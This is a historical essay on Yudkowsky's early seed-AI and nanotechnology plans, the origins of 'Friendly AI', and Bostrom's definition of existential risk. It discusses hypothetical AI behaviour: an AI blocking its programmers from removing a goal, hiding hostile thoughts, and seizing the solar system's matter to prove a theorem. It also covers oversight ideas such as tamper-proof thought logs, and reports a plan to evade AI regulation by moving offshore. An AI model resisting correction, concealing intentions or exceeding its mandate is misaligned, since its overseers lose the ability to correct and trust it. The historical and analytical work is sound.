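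2. Programmers use Aicore to find bugs and write software more cheaply. Information technology made up half of American capital spending, by Yudkowsky's figure, so companies would have a strong reason to adopt it.
3. An industry grows up around the framework, and its improvements flow back to the original project.
4. Developers build a compiler, the program that translates source code for a machine, that can optimise itself, and then systems that can redesign more and more of their own code.
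5. A nonprofit Singularity Institute pays to run the seed AI on rented supercomputers.

AI that works on source code appealed to him because it would sell and because it was a step towards AI that could rewrite itself. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter placing each pixel separately, because the brain has no part devoted to code as it does to vision.

He guessed that about $100,000 would get the work started and that $300,000 should be available to keep it going for three years. This would pay for two developers, including himself, which he admitted was unlikely to be enough to reach the Singularity. He hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would later provide the rest.

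Yudkowsky hoped to reach the Singularity without it becoming a question of public policy. He had dropped an earlier idea of running the final program across the Internet partly because it would invite regulation. If the United States restricted AI research, he wanted the project to be ready to move to Australia or even China, with copies of its work already stored offshore. As a last resort, the contributors could evade inspection by going underground and submitting code anonymously. Gubrud, by contrast, had wanted rivals to let one another inspect their territory.

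Yudkowsky spent less effort at this point on what goals the AI would have, partly because he expected superhuman minds to follow whatever was objectively moral (Yudkowsky, 1998), though Bostrom doubted that they would.

### If nanotechnology came first

By the time he wrote the plan, Yudkowsky thought the deadline might be closer to 2005 than to 2020. He described building a seed AI by then as possible but "damned tenuous", so he included several fallbacks.

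One was a survival station, probably in space, where some fraction of humanity could live through a nanowar. It would have to sustain life indefinitely and hold, or grow to hold, enough people for a viable culture. It would also have to exist before military nanotechnology did and stay out of the line of fire. Yudkowsky put saving the species ahead of saving individuals, including himself. He wanted engineers to do as much of the design as possible in advance, so that they could launch soon after the first assembler was built. He suggested taking research questions to the Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group (1999), a group within the National Space Society that published a newsletter on nanotechnology and space.

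The station fits badly with his August timetable, in which attack goo came three months before spaceships and almost two years before a lunar colony. Designing the station in advance might narrow this gap, but its builders would need to finish before the weapons designers, who could also prepare early.

Yudkowsky thought the most effective fallback was a "brute-force" seed AI. Programmers would design it ahead of time but could not run it until assemblers had produced nanocomputers, which he expected to be among their first products. The huge increase in computing power would then make up for a clumsy design. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky believed that it had examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, and had therefore won despite being about a billionth as smart. (The usual figure for Deep Blue is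 about 200 million positions a second.) It was harder to say whether search could replace understanding outside chess, but he thought the history of human evolution made it worth a try.

In March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) gave hardware requirements to list members who were discussing how to prevent a nanowar. He told them their task was hopeless in the long run, but they should try to delay the war until a couple of years after nanocomputers were invented. He said he needed at least 10^17 operations a second and 10^14 bytes of memory. Brute force would probably take 10^21 operations a second, which he described as a hundred times human capacity at a hundred times human speed. With 10^24, he could evolve a population of programs. He also wanted the machines to go to himself and the AI researchers Douglas Hofstadter, Douglas Lenat and Hans Moravec.

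Reactions were mixed. A member who posted as Zero Powers sarcastically thanked Yudkowsky for his "extropian can-do optimism". Another member thought nanotechnology might remove some causes of war, since the Taiwanese could build a second Taiwan, move there and give the old one to China.

Two other fallbacks were more desperate. One was for surgeons to attach molecular devices to a volunteer's neurons, in the hope of producing someone clever enough to finish the AI. Yudkowsky admitted that machines able to work safely inside a body would probably arrive after weapons that worked in the open air. The other was to store a record of AI research where survivors of a nuclear war could find it. If fear of nanotechnology set off such a war, he expected some people to survive, perhaps in Australia, and to face the same race again ten or fifty years later. Brown had argued that a nuclear war would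 only delay the Singularity by a few decades. Yudkowsky replied that the second race might go worse, since the resources for nanotechnology would probably recover faster than the Internet.

### Objections from the list

Brown mainly objected that nobody would get from a first assembler to a doomsday weapon quickly. He told Yudkowsky in December 1998 that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, and somebody would have to design them all. Until engineers could automate design, progress would come "in baby steps", and no group would get far ahead of the others. A week later Brown added that a machine able to outcompete everything in the biosphere would be a daunting project for early nanotechnologists. He thought military laboratories would probably build limited versions first and develop defences alongside them. Another member, Lyle Burkhead, argued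 that a system able to make anything, including copies of itself, would amount to an entire industrial economy.

Leitl (1998), in *Challenge of Design Complexity*, answered that living things, which nobody designed, are far more complex and robust than anything engineers have made. Molecular manufacturing would make computing power cheap, so engineers could let programs evolve designs too complicated to work out by hand. This is a fair reply to the claim that complexity needs designers. It has less force in the period Brown was describing, because the cheap computers would not exist yet and evolution took billions of years to produce its results.

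Brown's objection also mainly concerned accidents. In a passage that Sandberg (1999) quoted, Brown conceded that military action was "another matter", and that if engineers automated design well before the first assembler was built, whoever first used nanotechnology for war might get a few weeks' lead and become unbeatable.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, argued against Yudkowsky and others that a second group would soon make the same breakthrough, helped by knowing that it was possible, and that nobody could assume the first group would try to monopolise the technology. Yudkowsky replied that he had never assumed it would. He expected the first group to publish, and somebody less scrupulous to try for the monopoly.

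Brown ended up near a compromise, telling Yudkowsky that there was a "danger zone" when progress was neither slow nor extremely fast. Institutions could adapt to slow progress, and nobody could threaten the leader if progress were extremely fast. In between, governments would panic while the inventor was not yet powerful enough to stop them. Both men thought this zone was real but disagreed about how likely the world was to land in it. Neither had much evidence, since nobody had built an assembler or knew how long the design work would take.

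Brown also wondered whether a seed AI had to be so dangerous. He proposed building a powerful tool instead, a program that would pursue one goal and then stop, and that could not think about its own thinking or rewrite itself while running. It would improve more slowly, but people could have it sooner and might use it to enhance themselves. Yudkowsky answered that this tool would lack the features that made an AI useful. He argued that a program needs subgoals to break problems into parts, and that EURISKO would "collapse in a heap" if it could not observe which of its own methods worked. He saw a basic trade-off between usefulness and predictability. He then asked whether Brown trusted humans more than AIs, since he trusted almost no humans with that much power. Brown trusted no single being with it and preferred a large community of near equals who could restrain one another.

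Den Otter, by contrast, thought superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology. Den Otter called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas a Power, the list's word for a vastly superhuman mind, would be impossible to resist or predict. Den Otter told Yudkowsky that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he himself could transcend, and would leave for Mars if nanowar threatened in the meantime. Later that day, den Otter suggested that a small group pool its money and all upload together, since nobody could trust whoever went first.

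Yudkowsky put the chance of escape to Mars at effectively zero. He argued that if Powers were hostile, those that had once been human would be hostile too, so only one person could win and everyone would sabotage everyone else. Den Otter's odds of being that person started at one in six billion and could not exceed one in a hundred. Yudkowsky thought a Power might be benevolent, whereas goo had no capacity to spare anyone. He concluded that people were more likely to get what they wanted by building an AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.

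This strong claim depends on humanity's odds without AI. In a passage that Brown quoted back to him, Yudkowsky called the treatment humans would get from the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He added that this chance, even after allowing for the difficulty of getting that far, was ten times larger than all other happy outcomes combined. Together with the 30 per cent ceiling, this leaves at most about 3 per cent for survival by any other route, so the gamble was worth taking if he was right. Brown, however, gave humanity a "very good chance" of surviving even without early AI, which would make a coinflip with everyone's life a terrible bet. Brown still favoured speed, having heard no convincing story about why a Power would harm people, and pointed out that more people would die the longer practical immortality took.

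Yudkowsky was less certain in August, when he admitted that he might be making the mistake he attributed to Zyvex, and that perhaps any technology that could save the world could also destroy it two years earlier. He hoped that a seed AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it so quickly that nobody would have time to misuse it.

### The Singularity Institute

On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the institute's official purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In a 2001 announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky described its long-term purpose as implementing the Singularity directly.

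By September 2000 much of the plan was out of date. Yudkowsky now thought he understood seed AI well enough for a private team to build one in three stages, with fewer resources than he had expected. The institute did not intend to release its work as open source, and it might not need an AI industry. He kept the old strategy in reserve in case the problem proved harder.

In October 2000, an introduction to the Singularity on the institute's website estimated that its AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but called this a guess that depended heavily on funding. Neither the AI nor the nanowar had arrived by the end of 2020.

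## Where "Friendly AI" came from, 1999–2001

In 1999, Yudkowsky planned for a race in which AI had to arrive before nanotechnology. He worried less about the AI's goals, because he expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what was objectively right and do it. Within two years he had written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which devotes almost 280 pages to giving an AI benevolent goals that would stay benevolent while it rewrote itself. He changed his mind mostly in public, on the Extropians list.

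### An argument that left little to worry about

In early September 2000, a few weeks after the founding of the Singularity Institute, Zero Powers asked the list why an AI would want to be friendly to people. Zero Powers imagined being the machine and resenting lesser minds for wasting its time on their "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky replied that this resentment was a product of human evolution, and that nobody could predict how a superintelligence would behave from their own feelings. If all ultimate goals were arbitrary, as he thought likely, the machine should do what people asked "for lack of anything better to do".

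Zero Powers then asked what would happen once the AI began to ask existential questions. Yudkowsky replied that if there is no objective morality, the questions have no answers and the AI would have no reason to drop its original goals. If there is one, he said, the programmers' initial suggestions "will get junked anyway" in favour of something better. He refused to consider stopping the AI from asking such questions, because that would mean treating it as an adversary.

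This argument is reassuring only if people ask for the right thing and the objectively right thing turns out to be good for people. Another member, Jon Reeves, wondered why a superintelligence would bother to exterminate billions. Yudkowsky agreed that it would have no motive to. The possibility under discussion was that it would "perceive no particular difference between humans and other pieces of matter" and use people for spare parts, which it could do while obeying its instructions perfectly.

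Yudkowsky didn't think people could control such a machine either. When Michael Lorrey proposed oversight systems that would put down a sociopathic superintelligence, Yudkowsky answered that the overseer would have to be more intelligent than the AI. He also objected to the word "control", because a slavemaster controls somebody who already has conflicting desires, whereas programmers decide which desires an AI has. He denied that anyone would do "research" in this area, since "one gets it right the first time". But he wanted an AI that would recover from its programmers' mistakes, and most of *Creating Friendly AI* is an attempt to work out how to build one.

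By 6 November, Yudkowsky was telling the list that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about the issue because he had assumed objective morality by default. He said he had got over this and could now describe Friendliness strictly in terms of cause and effect.

The revised *Singularitarian Principles* of April 2001 are more hesitant. Yudkowsky recalled having been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and that being super-ethical meant being kind and loving. He still thought the first belief was probably true, but now said the second was unknown. He refused to hope for a happy future that "contravenes the ultimate good", and allowed that superintelligences might be right to break people up for atoms. Two months later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he described objective morality as "probably nonexistent".

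Yudkowsky is now better known for a later and larger change of mind. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes him as a former evangelist for superintelligence who "changed his mind very radically". In 2001 he still wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible and called nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI.

### Dating the phrase

Yudkowsky used the phrase "a friendly AI", with a small "f", in his reply to Lorrey on 5 September 2000. This is an early use and perhaps the first, although the thread's title already asked why an AI would want to be friendly. The SL4 list might hold an earlier example, since Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel were discussing the subject there that autumn. The word "Friendly" also appears in the institute's purpose as given in a later timeline of its history, but that doesn't prove that the founders used the word in July.

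By 1 October, Yudkowsky was writing "Friendly" with a capital letter, and Eugene Leitl asked him to stop because "it means different things to different people". Leitl's example was a child molester who believes he is being friendly to the child. Yudkowsky kept the capital letter, which at least marked the word as a technical term. He had also given a talk on the subject at a Foresight Institute gathering, which he and Brian Atkins mentioned later that month.

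*Creating Friendly AI* began in September as a short addition to *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky's paper on how to design a seed AI. On 18 April 2001, he announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that the addition had grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the paper. In a news item labelled "smart-allies-not-enemies", the Foresight Institute invited its readers to comment. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June.

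### What the design had to withstand

Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems that can make plans in the real world, including systems far beyond human ability. The definition concerns behaviour, so it does not require an AI to replicate human friendship. He ruled out any design that relied on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, because such a design would fail once the AI became clever enough.

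He also asked designers to be conservative in the way engineers are. Somebody forecasting the income from a toll bridge is being conservative if they assume half the expected traffic. The engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. In the same way, a cautious forecaster might assume that an AI will improve slowly and depend on the human economy, and that somebody can always pull the plug. Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume the following instead:

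- The AI goes from its starting point to superintelligence in weeks or hours.
- It has its own nanotechnology, so it doesn't need human cooperation.
- It could probably hide hostile thoughts if it wanted to.
- Its programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors.

Yudkowsky thought a rapid rise was also the most likely outcome, while Goertzel expected an AI that would improve slowly and work within the human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to change Goertzel's mind, or at least get him to agree that designers should prepare for the faster case.

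Part of Yudkowsky's argument was that a superintelligence can affect billions of people, while an AI that runs a city's traffic can endanger a few million. If probability is multiplied by the number of people affected, a 0.1 per cent chance of a superintelligence deserves as much attention as the certainty of a traffic AI. He said he was not strictly a utilitarian of this kind, but he thought the comparison showed that probability alone should not decide which scenarios to prepare for.

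He divided the work into content, acquisition and structure. Content is what the AI needs to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition is its ability to learn that content, and structure is what makes it want to learn it. He concentrated on structure. He reasoned that any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning, so the problem specific to Friendly AI was to direct that ability towards morality.

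He assumed the AI's goals would follow what he called volition-based Friendliness. The AI should not cause unwanted pain, death or alteration, should try to address them where it finds them, and should try to fulfil people's requests. On this view, death might be wrong only because the person does not want to die.

Yudkowsky's most extreme example was a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as the operating system for all matter in human space. It would make killing somebody without permission as impossible as breaking a law of physics. Leitl was tired of reading on the list about "how wonderful the sysop will be" and asked for results. Yudkowsky answered that he was getting sick of Leitl's attitude. In *Creating Friendly AI* he called the Sysop a side issue and a possible consequence of altruism rather than part of the design. But the example shows how powerful an AI he expected the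 design to make safe.

### Supergoals and subgoals

A supergoal is something the AI values for its own sake. A subgoal is something it values only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to a supergoal. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the AI calculates the value of a subgoal from the value of what it expects the subgoal to lead to. Suppose doing A is worth 23.75 to the AI and not doing it is worth 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A is then worth 83 per cent of that difference, or 12.29. If the AI learns something that reduces the difference to 10.06, the event's value falls to 8.35 without a programmer changing anything.

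Yudkowsky applied this to an AI that a company might sell for searching data. The AI tries to be efficient because that helps it fulfil users' requests, and it fulfils requests because this usually leads to Friendliness, its only supergoal. It might be 98 per cent confident that fulfilling a request leads to Friendliness. The other 2 per cent leaves room for exceptions, and his example was a request from Saddam Hussein.

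Without such a link, a traffic-control AI whose supergoal is to reduce congestion might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It would do this because their deaths wouldn't frustrate any of its goals, not because it fanatically valued traffic above people. If it reduced congestion only to help people get where they want to go, running them over would defeat that purpose.

Yudkowsky had complained in September 2000 that nobody else in the discussion was tracking this distinction. He thought that past a certain level of intelligence, people could tell an AI what to achieve but no longer how. The AI would then be responsible for correcting mistakes in its subgoals, but a mistaken supergoal would direct everything it did.

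### Why an AI would not hit back

Yudkowsky devoted a long chapter to human motives that people wrongly expect in machines. His main example is an AI whose robot body gets a punch on the nose. An inexperienced AI might conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. With some knowledge of human intentions, it might ask its attacker whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch its own nose every so often. Yudkowsky thought that hitting back would take "incredible genius" to invent from scratch, because the AI would have to work out the following:

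1. The attacker meant to do damage.
2. The attacker was opposing the AI as a whole, much as one chess player opposes another, and had no particular interest in its nose.
3. People are less likely to attack somebody who might retaliate.
4. Retaliation would therefore serve the AI's own supergoals.

People do not go through these steps, because evolution gave them anger. Yudkowsky argued that genes cannot store an abstract theory of deterrence, and that human neurons, which fire about 200 times a second, are too slow to work one out during a fight. A computer running at two billion ticks a second could repeat the reasoning every time. Replacing that reasoning with a reflex might save a millisecond, but the AI would sometimes retaliate when doing so went against its current goals. An AI that understood this would have good reason not to install the reflex.

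He took the same view of selfishness, political rebellion and the abuse of power. All three depend on complicated mental machinery that natural selection built and that does not appear by itself in source code.

This is a strong argument against the resentful robots of films, but an AI can resist people without resenting them. Yudkowsky's traffic controller needs 512 gigabytes of memory to predict congestion, so it has a reason to resist anyone removing any of it, even though it has no concept of hatred. He knew about this problem, and the April draft's table of contents lists a section on "convergent subgoals".

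He also noted, as an exception, that a fairly stupid AI might get the idea of punching back from human literature, or might burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it. Today's language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, are closer to this exception than to the blank slate he had in mind.

### Goals as guesses

An AI without human motives will not necessarily accept correction. Suppose it has three supergoals, all correct by definition, and its programmers want to remove the third. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue only two of the three things it now values if it allows the change, so it prevents the change to keep all three.

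Yudkowsky's remedy was "external reference semantics", which means that the AI treats its goals as uncertain descriptions of something outside its own mind. An AI that believes the sky is blue can discover that it was mistaken, and changing the word "blue" in its memory does not repaint the sky. He wanted it to think about Friendliness in the same way, and compared three ways for it to represent its aim:

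- *It pursues whatever its memory stores under "Friendliness".* The AI can then replace the contents with something easier. Yudkowsky called this wireheading, a term for stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly.
- *It pursues a fixed description of Friendliness.* It has no reason to replace the description, but it will also defend it against the people who wrote it.
- *It pursues the thing that the description approximates.* The programmers' corrections are then evidence about what it was trying to achieve all along.

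Yudkowsky illustrated the third option with Bayesian arithmetic, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. In his example, the AI starts out 90 per cent sure that some action X is Friendly. It also estimates how often a programmer would comment on X and how often the comment would be right. His figures for 100,000 possible cases are as follows.

| | Programmer calls X Friendly | Programmer calls X unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
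|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly (90,000 cases) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly (10,000 cases) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Chance that X is Friendly after this response | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

One comment from the programmer is almost enough to settle the question, even when it contradicts what the AI believed. Silence counts slightly in favour of X, because in this example programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad.

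The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to ask its programmers. Suppose Friendliness could mean either of two things, and the AI will choose correctly 90 per cent of the time if it asks and 50 per cent if it does not. Asking is better whichever meaning is right, so the AI can see that the answer is valuable before knowing what it is. It also has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from learning more.

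Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals would not be enough. If certain signals raise or lower each goal's weight, calling that weight a probability "doesn't make it one", and the AI might come to pursue the signals.

He also acknowledged that the AI's trust in its programmers is circular, since it believes what they say about Friendliness because they have told it that they are reliable. This does no harm if they are reliable, but unreliable programmers would say the same thing, so their reassurances cannot remove a doubt that the AI has for independent reasons.

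This was also his case against unbreakable rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm people. Yudkowsky granted that such rules have "a strong instinctive appeal", but argued that a seed AI would eventually realise that a programmer had put the rule in its source code, and would then have to decide whether to trust the programmer. He thought the subject had little to do with "endless lists of proscriptions for hapless AIs to follow".

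### Correcting the programmers

Asking the programmers helps only as far as they know the answer. They may be prejudiced, or have sound moral intuitions they can't explain. To address this, Yudkowsky proposed "shaper/anchor semantics", in which the AI studies what causes people to make their moral judgements.

A shaper is an influence on what somebody comes to value, such as a preference for consistent principles or a tendency to give up beliefs that rest on factual errors. An anchor is a judgement whose causes are partly unknown, as when a programmer thinks something is a good idea but can't say why. The AI treats the judgement as a pointer to something in the programmer's mind that it should investigate.

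Yudkowsky imagined a planet with a violent political conflict over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want to drive on the right and the Sinisters on the left. An AI that copied its programmers' opinions would join one of the factions. If it instead looked for the causes of those opinions, it would find that both factions want fewer accidents but disagree about how to get them, and it could use accident figures to settle the dispute.

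In Yudkowsky's design, shapers help define supergoals but cannot override them. He wanted to avoid an AI whose highest goal was to find supergoals that satisfied people, because it might alter people's brains until they were satisfied. His AI's existing respect for consent would rule out such a plan.

"Causal validity semantics", which the April draft called "causal rewrite semantics", extends the idea to the AI's own design. The AI regards its goal system as the result of a chain of causes that began with its programmers' intentions. If part of the system exists only because of a misunderstanding, the AI treats that part as a mistake, even if nobody else has noticed. People reason this way when they give up a belief after learning that it came from an unreliable source. Yudkowsky called the underlying rule, that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause, "enormously powerful" but also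 "fundamentally flawed". The rule ultimately requires a first cause that is valid in itself, and he doubted that there was one.

He used four versions of a story to show what the different parts were for. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

1. With a fixed supergoal, the AI rejects any correction, because a correction would mean fewer copies.
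2. The programmer adds a higher goal of satisfying him with the AI's goals. The AI decides to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction.
3. With causal validity semantics, the AI understands that his words were only evidence of what a sane version of him would want. It accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the American Midwest.
4. With better external reference semantics and some training in caution, the AI thinks for a few more seconds and asks whether he really meant copies.

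In the last version, the AI reasons that a ten-second delay would do little harm if it is right, whereas obliterating the Midwest by mistake would be much worse. Part of its caution comes from "ethical injunctions", rules it follows even when its own reasoning favours an exception. Yudkowsky compared this to always leaving for the airport thirty minutes early, because nobody can list everything that might cause a delay. The AI would also go through "wisdom tournaments", in which it had to make Friendly decisions with some of its reasoning switched off or with human-like biases added.

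Yudkowsky hoped that all this would lead to "not a Friendly AI, but the Friendly AI", the same result whichever team built it. He still held a weaker form of his old belief in objective morality. He no longer expected every superintelligence to find the right values, but he thought that an AI designed to look for them, and given some of the right content to start with, might reach the same values as any other such AI. He pointed out that even moral relativists rely on facts, logic and traits that all humans share. This is a reason to expect some agreement, but people who accept the same facts can still disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety. In *SIAI critique*, Bill Hibbard later objected that values can only come from other values.

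### A mathematical problem that ends the world

In autumn 2000, Marvin Minsky attended Yudkowsky's talk at the Foresight gathering. According to Yudkowsky, Minsky suggested that an AI assigned to solve the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might kill everyone to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky thought this was an elementary confusion of subgoals with supergoals. He complained that Minsky seemed to have learned nothing from the talk, and dismissed him "unless something new pops up".

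*Creating Friendly AI* includes a version with the Riemann hypothesis, another conjecture about prime numbers, which is still unproved. Somebody asks an AI to solve it, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone. Yudkowsky named this the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" and recalled first hearing it from Minsky, in slightly different words.

An example with invented numbers shows how the goal system was supposed to prevent this. Suppose a proof is worth 1, and the AI has a 10 per cent chance of finding it with its existing computers and a 99 per cent chance using the whole solar system. If proving the hypothesis is its supergoal, the first plan is worth 0.10 and the second 0.99. The calculation doesn't include human deaths, so the AI chooses the second plan.

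In Yudkowsky's design, the proof is only a subgoal. The AI pursues it because somebody asked for it, and it fulfils requests because this usually leads to Friendliness, its supergoal. Killing everyone would violate the supergoal that made the request worth fulfilling. If the deaths count as a loss of even a million, a plan that kills everyone is worth about minus a million, so the AI uses the computers it already has.

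The AI's uncertainty about its goals was a further safeguard. If it had somehow concluded that the requester wanted the solar system converted, it should still have checked first, as in the fourth version of the story. When people try to interfere, as they do in Minsky's version, an AI that treats its goals as guesses would take this as evidence that it had misunderstood its goals, and would have less reason to see the people as an obstacle.

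These safeguards work only if the AI foresees that its plan will kill people and already understands that this is bad. Yudkowsky pointed out that the story is shocking because everyone who hears it knows that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. This judgement relies on a great deal of mental complexity that people do not notice, and he thought that an AI that fully understood the same complexity might not need crude restrictions. That is plausible, but most of the difficulty is in giving the AI that understanding. He dismissed Minsky too quickly, because people can recognise the mistake much more easily than they can build a machine that avoids it.

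The design also would not stop a less careful developer from making the mathematical problem a supergoal, so the Singularity Institute had to persuade other people to use the design.

### The guidelines and the missing code

In April 2001 the institute released guidelines that Yudkowsky described as recommendations for developing Friendly AI, with *Creating Friendly AI* as background. They included features that might soon be needed to ensure that developers could add the rest of the design later. The Foresight Institute already had guidelines for developers of molecular nanotechnology. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus.

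Declan McCullagh covered the release for Wired on 19 April under the title "Making HAL Your Pal". Yudkowsky liked the title but thought the article was too much about him. In an email that Leitl (2001) forwarded to the Extropians in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky wished that McCullagh had explained at least one technical idea, such as probabilistic supergoals. He suggested that even saying that Friendliness is what the AI "wants to do", not something imposed on it, would have intrigued readers. He also regretted not telling McCullagh that "any damn fool" could design a system that works when nothing goes wrong, which was why the document was so long.

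People who complained that the institute had no code annoyed him more. He agreed that it had none and said it was begging for the money to start writing some. He thought the government might well interfere with the Singularity. He did not claim that the institute was likely to succeed, only that its plan had the best chance available.

*Creating Friendly AI* impressed some influential transhumanists. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and Drexler thought it began to fill one of the largest gaps in people's understanding of the future.

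*Creating Friendly AI* did not contain enough detail for a programmer to build a Friendly AI. Its diagrams contain boxes with labels such as "Fulfill user requests", and Yudkowsky warned that these resemble an AI's thoughts about as closely as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. He did not say how a computer would represent a concept like "user" or "consent", or recognise a real example of one. Nor did he give an algorithm for discovering shapers in a human brain. He thought learning Friendliness was probably harder, in absolute terms, than the structural problem he focused on, but he left it to general progress in AI.

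The document has no mathematical proof that an AI's goals would survive its own rewriting, and Yudkowsky was not looking for one. His glossary includes a "Law of Pragmatism", which states that any kind of thinking that can be formalised mathematically is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. The assumptions called for zero unrecoverable errors in the first AI to exceed human ability, but the institute had no proof to check or program to test, so it was hard to know whether the design would work.

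Yudkowsky described a "flight recorder" that would let people reconstruct everything the AI had computed, but concluded that only very well-funded projects could afford one. He suggested a cheaper system that would write summaries of the AI's thoughts to a record the AI could not alter. If the AI decided to hide something, the decision would be recorded before the AI could act on it. This would work only if the intention showed up in the summaries and a person recognised it. The programmers would have to develop the system with the AI's help, while the AI was still Friendly enough to give it.

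## How "existential risk" was defined, 2001–2002

In April 2001, the month the Singularity Institute released its guidelines, Nick Bostrom spoke at a Foresight Institute gathering about ways humanity's future could go permanently wrong. He listed badly programmed AI and self-replicating machines alongside nuclear war, asteroids and technological stagnation, and called each an "existential risk". He developed the talk into a paper that gave the term the meaning it still usually has.

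### From a Foresight gathering to a journal

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015) gives the talk's full title, which ends with "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom told the Foresight Institute's readers that he had given the talk to a special interest group. Foresight's schedule for that weekend lists such sessions for only two groups, SingularityWatch and the Singularity Institute, so he may have spoken to one of them.

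The phrase reached the Extropians list almost at once. On 22 April, the last day of the gathering, Prengel (2001) posted *Transvision 2001, June 22-24, Berlin*, the programme of the fourth European conference on transhumanism. In his abstract, Bostrom promised a classification of "existential risks and threats". Eight days later, Yudkowsky wrote of "planetary risks", noted in brackets that Bostrom called them "existential", and asked him whether the paper was out yet. Bostrom (2001) posted *Existential Risks* to the list on 12 May and said he would present it again in Berlin. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*, published *Existential risks* (2002) in March 2002, when Bostrom was teaching philosophy at Yale.

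Yudkowsky's aside suggests that the term was new to the list and that he thought of it as Bostrom's. Earlier names were plainer, such as the heading "Extinction of intelligent life" in Bostrom's *What is Transhumanism?* (1998). Under that heading, Bostrom mentioned nuclear, chemical and biological disasters and warned that nanotechnology might favour attackers over defenders. He discussed superintelligence only elsewhere in the essay, as something people might soon build.

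At a May 2000 gathering, the Foresight Institute held a session called "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI". According to its *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering*, participants were to assume that human-level AI would probably arrive in 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident, and could reprogram its own goals. An Extropians post that September had the heading *Doomsday scenarios*.

Bostrom changed his wording during 2001. In the abstract he posted in May, he warned of threats that could ruin "the potential of human civilization". In the published abstract, he refers instead to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes non-human minds such as uploads and AIs.

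Bostrom's acknowledgments name many of the people who had developed the ideas he was classifying. Gubrud, Freitas, Hanson and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute commented on the paper, and Bostrom had discussed it with Bill Joy and the ethicist Peter Singer. He cited a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* but did not thank its author, Yudkowsky. He also did not thank Richard Smalley, who thought assemblers impossible. In February 2002, during a thread about the ten most likely ways for the world to end, Atkins recommended the paper to the Extropians as "one of the more definitive works in this area".

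### What Bostrom took from John Leslie

He also thanked John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, whose book *The End of the World* (1996) had already catalogued the ways humanity might die out. A review, Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), reproduces the list, which includes nuclear war, engineered diseases, nanotechnology, computers, asteroids, aliens, an unwillingness to rear children, and a physics experiment that destroys space as we know it. Leslie also allowed for "Something-we-know-not-what".

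Most of these reappear in Bostrom's paper, which has an entry for "something unforeseen" in each of its classes. Bostrom called Leslie's book excellent and cited it for facts about plutonium stocks and past mass extinctions, but he disagreed with Leslie about what to worry about most. *The end is nigh* (Leslie 1996) puts gray goo two or three centuries away. Leslie thought ordinary computers were the nearer threat, partly because they help control nuclear weapons and partly because some AI researchers thought it might be good if computers replaced everybody. Bostrom put nanotechnology first, and he feared that an AI would kill people because its designers had made a mistake.

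They also differed over the doomsday argument. Leslie estimated that about one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. People alive today therefore have a fairly ordinary place in human history if humanity dies out soon, but are among a tiny minority born near the beginning if it lasts for millions of years. Leslie treated this as evidence that humanity will die out soon, and raised his estimate of the probability of extinction within five centuries from 5 to 40 per cent. That increase means treating the evidence as about thirteen times more likely if humanity has a short future than if it has a long one.

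Bostrom thought that the argument might be sound in theory but that the actual situation did not meet some of its conditions. He therefore used Leslie's catalogue without Leslie's main reason for pessimism.

### Scope, intensity and the definition

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect (scope) and how badly they affect each person (intensity). A harm is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope. It is "terminal" if it kills them or, like a life sentence in prison, permanently prevents them from living anything like the life they want. The examples in the table are mostly his.

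| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Somebody steals your car | You die in a car crash |
| Local | A country has a recession | A people suffers genocide |
| Global | The ozone layer gets thinner | Existential disaster |

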